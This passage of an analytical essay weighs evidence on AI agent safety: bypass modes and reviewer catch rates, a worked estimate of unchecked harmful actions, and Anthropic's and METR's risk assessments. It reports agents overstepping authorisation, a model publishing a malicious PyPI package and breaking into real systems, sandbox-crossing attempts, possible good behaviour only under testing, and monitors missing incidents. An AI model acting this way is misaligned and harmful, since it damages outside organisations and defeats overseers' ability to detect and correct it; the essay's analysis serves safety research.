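It also doesn't show how often the two conditions occur together. Suppose 25% of sessions run without any check and, to invent a figure, 20% can reach a live system. The share with both could be anywhere from 0%, if people with live access always keep the checks on, to 20%, if they always turn them off. Multiplying the percentages gives 5%, but that is right only if the two choices are unrelated, and some people, like the engineer at Gusto, are more careful around live services.

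Some harms, such as deleting files, take almost no skill, but capable models can now do much more. Anthropic has since published a fuller assessment of the evaluations in which its models broke into real systems. One of those models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

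Agents seem to be worse at hiding what they do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. According to its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but the agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. This is only moderately reassuring, because an agent that had hidden its actions well wouldn't be in the collection.

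There is little direct evidence on whether agents can tell when their actions won't be checked. A command that the user approves may look the same to the agent as one that ran without a prompt, and the agent can't see whether someone will read the log later. The closest evidence is on what models do when they think a situation is real, and it is mixed. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. In the company's simulations of the 2026 break-ins, models took severely harmful actions only when they described at least part of the situation as fake.

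A model's stated beliefs are also a poor guide. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, but later judged this claim too strong. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed the harm at once, but such reports can't include harm that users never noticed. Detection can take months even at a specialist company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find out until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources and found no other case as severe. The evidence doesn't show how long a similar break-in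 would go unnoticed at a company that doesn't search its agents' logs.

### A worked estimate

Of the five conditions, only the lack of a check has enough published figures for even a rough estimate. Imagine that agents attempt 100 harmful actions, spread evenly over all sessions. Let *b* be the share of sessions in bypass mode, and *c* the share of harmful actions that users or a reviewer catch in the other sessions. The number that run is then

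100 × [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

With a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, 25 of the 100 actions run unchecked. If the other 75 go to users who catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop about ten and about 90 run in total. If the 75 go to a reviewer that catches 89%, it misses about eight, and about 33 run in total, including the 25 from bypass mode.

The table shows how many of the 100 actions would run with other bypass shares and catch rates.

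| Share caught outside bypass mode | No bypass | 10% bypass | 25% bypass | 40% bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 86 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| 19% (auto mode on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks) | 81 | 83 | 86 | 89 |
| 41% (three times the testers' rate) | 59 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| 60% (Yan's participants who approved each action) | 40 | 46 | 55 | 64 |
| 89% (auto mode on the testers' commands) | 11 | 20 | 33 | 47 |

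Getting people out of bypass mode does little good if they then approve almost everything. At the testers' catch rate, cutting the bypass share from 25% to 10% stops only two more actions. With a reviewer that catches 89%, the same change stops 13 more. If a quarter of sessions stayed in bypass mode, improving that reviewer to catch 99% would stop only seven or eight more. A company that already has a good automated reviewer may gain more by persuading its remaining bypass users to switch than by improving the reviewer.

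### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 90 is probably too low for the conditions it applies to, because it is based on the assumption that every harmful action outside bypass mode triggers a prompt. If broad allow rules let half of the harmful actions in manual sessions run without a prompt, the total rises to 95.

That increase is small only because the testers caught so few harmful actions to begin with. For users who catch 60% of the harmful actions they see, the same rules would raise the total from 55 to 78. Broad rules therefore reduce protection more for careful users than for careless ones.

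Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so they affect the figure of 33 much less. But it also lets the agent edit most project files without a classifier check, and any harmful edits would add to the 33.

The 13.6% and 89% come from planted commands whose danger was obvious, so both may be too high for real commands. If auto mode caught only 19%, as it did on the ambiguous tasks, 86 of the 100 actions would run instead of 33.

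Harmful actions probably aren't spread evenly across sessions either. If bypass sessions are longer and contain, on average, twice as many harmful actions as other sessions, 40% of all harmful actions happen in bypass mode, and the last column of the table applies. But if half of the bypass sessions run in sealed containers with nothing valuable inside, about 12 of the 25 unchecked actions do no real damage.

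The estimate also assumes 100 harmful attempts, although some models make far more than others. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how often planted instructions could take over an agent. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's full-access mode. The second rate is about 200 times the first, a far larger gap than any in the table. Neither setup had automated review, so most of the difference probably came from the models. The test needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that for prompt injection, the choice of model can matter more than the permission mode.

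Most of these actions would harm one person or one firm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a larger danger, in which a model uses its access inside a powerful organisation to make a much greater catastrophe more likely later, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Deleting a customer database doesn't give an agent that kind of power.

### The argument that agents hold back

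Some people find this much freedom reassuring. They argue that agents often could do serious harm, and could tell that nothing would stop them, but rarely do it, so something in the agents themselves must be holding them back.

The most careful published version of this argument is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that its earlier models weren't good enough at deception to hide a consistent harmful goal across a very large number of sessions, so if any of them had had one, the company would have expected to see warning signs after release. It saw none, and concludes that its training tends to produce models without dangerous goals.

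METR gives the same kind of evidence some weight. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". METR is more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's version of the argument depends on agents being bad at hiding, which is easier to test than whether they know that nobody is checking. Its conclusion is also more modest. The lack of incidents doesn't have to show restraint, since a model without dangerous goals has nothing to hold back from.

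How much a clean record proves depends on how likely a model with harmful goals would have been to give itself away. Let *a* be the probability someone assigned to such goals before seeing the record, and *x* the chance that a model with those goals would have done something noticeable by now. If models without such goals never cause an incident of this kind, the probability after a clean record is

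*a*(1 − *x*) / [*a*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *a*].

Someone who first put the probability of such a model at 10%, and thinks it would have had a 90% chance of revealing itself, should now put that probability at about 1%. If they think it had only a 10% chance of revealing itself, they should still be at about 9%. People can therefore agree about the record and still disagree about how reassuring it is.

### Do agents often have a real chance, and do they know it?

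Most sessions probably offer little chance to do serious harm, since the agent may be working on a student's project or a test database. But Anthropic says that when Mythos Preview was used inside the company, it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions that worry the company. Anthropic also says it couldn't rule out any of the routes to harm based on limits to the model's access alone, although the model had no permission to manage access controls.

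Agent sessions outside AI companies have modest reach, but their number partly makes up for it. If only 1% of 10 million sessions can reach an important live system, there are still 100,000 opportunities for harm. Anyone who says that agents rarely do harm would then have to compare the number of incidents with those 100,000 sessions, not with all 10 million. Nobody can make that comparison properly until someone measures what agents can reach.

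It is also unclear how many of these opportunities an agent would recognise. Harnesses and AI companies log many sessions, and an agent that expects someone to read the log has a reason to behave well even if it has harmful aims. Companies may read little of what they log. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents only as part of its response to the 2026 incidents. But deterrence depends on whether the agent expects someone to read the log, so it may behave well for that reason even in a session that nobody reviews.

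An agent might also suspect that an ordinary session is a test. In its main disagreement with Anthropic, METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. This is less of a concern in real use, since most sessions contain the messy details of someone's work, but an agent with harmful aims could still treat every unusually good opportunity as a trap.

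Anthropic replies that such caution would be hard to keep up, because a model would need great skill never to misjudge its chances. The company thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any less capable model could have followed that strategy without some failures. It concedes that if a model did decide it couldn't risk getting caught, its good behaviour wouldn't be sufficient evidence of alignment.

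METR was less sure, and marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

The reply gets weaker as models improve. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it gave less weight to the record of its older models because the increase in ability was larger than between earlier releases. It also reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when researchers explicitly told it to.

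### Is serious harm really rare?

Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in at most one in about 1,900 public coding sessions, and Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing that severe except the four break-ins the company already knew about. But the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that deliberately did poor safety research or slipped a subtle flaw into its code.

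Good safeguards can also keep the number of harmful outcomes low. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a blocked action isn't evidence of alignment, and that researchers rarely measure attempted violations. If auto mode stops an agent from shutting down 2,000 pods, the attempt won't appear in a count of accidents, even though the agent showed no restraint. To use an agent's conduct as evidence about it, researchers would have to count its attempts, including failed ones.

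METR also criticizes Anthropic for never saying how often a model could misbehave, or in what ways, before this would count against the claim that it has no dangerous goals. Without a threshold, the company can describe each new incident as a known and tolerable kind of failure. The same criticism applies to any argument that relies on misbehavior being rare.

*Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of behaviour can verify, argues that such tests are weakest on hidden objectives and deception, and calls for evidence from inside the model as well. It cites research on reasoning models in which an internal signal of the intention to refuse fell sharply before the model produced its answer, which a reader of the output alone would have missed. Anthropic has done a limited amount of this work, by its own account, and finds the results reassuring. Anthropic's later study of Mythos 5 was less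 reassuring, because the internal evidence weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

### Restraint or lack of motive

If agents rarely do harm when they could, that may be because they have no reason to. A coding agent gains nothing by destroying the company it writes software for. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view of the agents that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

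Whether an agent is restrained or indifferent to harm may not matter to someone deciding whether to run it on the current task, but it matters a great deal when the task changes. An indifferent agent becomes dangerous as soon as harm would help it finish a job, while a restrained one would still hold back. The informative sessions are therefore those in which causing harm is the easiest way to succeed.

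The break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations were sessions of this kind, and they contain some evidence of restraint:

- An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
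- The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task.

But the restraint was unreliable. When Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about one time in 18. Mythos 5 continued when the researchers made it clearer that it wasn't in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. These models seem to have been somewhat reluctant to harm outsiders, but their drive to finish the task often overcame that reluctance or led them to explain the evidence away.

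Lack of ability was once a third explanation. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reported that scheming was rare outside the lab, and that some people thought models weren't yet powerful enough to do real harm. The 2026 break-ins make it much less plausible that models are too weak to harm a single company. Lack of ability may still explain why nobody has found an agent that kept a damaging secret for months.

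### The argument from overreach and accidents

Other researchers look at how agents behave and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They say agents regularly exceed their authority, even when no attacker is involved and nobody has asked them to. The damage then depends mainly on what an agent can reach, so wider access will lead to worse harm. On this view, the lack of a catastrophe so far is due more to the limits around agents than to the agents themselves.

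In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that AI companies have wrongly applied to agents a method designed for chatbots, training the model to refuse harmful requests. A piece of text can largely be judged on its own, but whether an action is acceptable depends on who authorised it and where it happens. They report that models trained this way learn to recognise surface patterns instead of intent and that the training makes agents fail at long tasks before any threat appears. They conclude that safety has to come from least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires and enforcing that limit outside the model.

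The broadest measurement comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark based on 6,864 runs across different models and harnesses. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Giving models more time to reason didn't consistently lower the rate. Among runs that finished the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, about the same as the rate for all runs.

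The benchmark includes matched pairs of tasks in which exceeding authority caused direct harm to someone's safety or privacy in one task but not in the other. Agents overstepped at similar rates in both. This challenges the idea that agents restrain themselves, because if they held back from causing harm, they should have overstepped less often when harm would follow.

The Mythos 5 break-in is the most serious case for this side, because the model harmed real outsiders while claiming that its surroundings were simulated. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual results from the session without the earlier context. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue. One of the company's newer monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.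 Anthropic's tests suggest that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but mostly not the internal research model.

These incidents led Anthropic to raise its broad estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### How far the overreach evidence goes

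The benchmark's 19.2% measures how often agents overstepped on its own tasks, not in ordinary work. The paper presents it as one in five of the tasks a user delegates, which would be right only if real tasks led agents to overstep as often as the benchmark's do. Many of the unauthorised actions may also have been ones a user would forgive, like the call to the airport in Yan's study.

Results from simulations are also open to doubt. Anthropic has described models that covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud in simulated high-stakes scenarios, and it presents these cases as early warnings, not real incidents. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, the UK's AI Security Institute argues that some studies of this kind rely on anecdotes from unrealistic settings, lack control conditions, and confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do.

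The criticism applies less to the break-ins, which harmed real organisations. But they happened during hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its follow-up tests give some reason to doubt this. Mythos 5 tried to cross a sandbox boundary about 60% of the time in simulated software engineering, data and operations tasks that it couldn't complete otherwise.

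Newer models did better. Claude Opus 5 tried to cross the boundary in 15% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. In a simulated version of the original hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so all three figures are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is large.

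Some overreach also comes from agents not knowing what their commands do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent the effects of each command and lets it undo them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. This suggests that agents cause accidents of this kind more from ignorance than from indifference to harm. In the other three tasks, the agents saw the changes as consistent with their goal.

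Li and Zhao therefore go too far in concluding that training can't make an agent's actions safe. The newer Claude models have improved a lot, and one model oversteps less than half as often as another in the same harness, which wouldn't happen if training made no difference. Li and Zhao's practical advice is still sound, because even in the benchmark's best result, about one run in ten was unauthorised.

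The two arguments are mostly about different dangers, so both could be right. Anthropic's argument is about whether a model secretly pursues a harmful goal, and nothing in the break-ins suggests that one did. The models stuck to their assigned exercise and didn't try to hide the evidence. Li and Zhao's is about agents that do damage while trying to finish a task, as these models did to the organisations they attacked.
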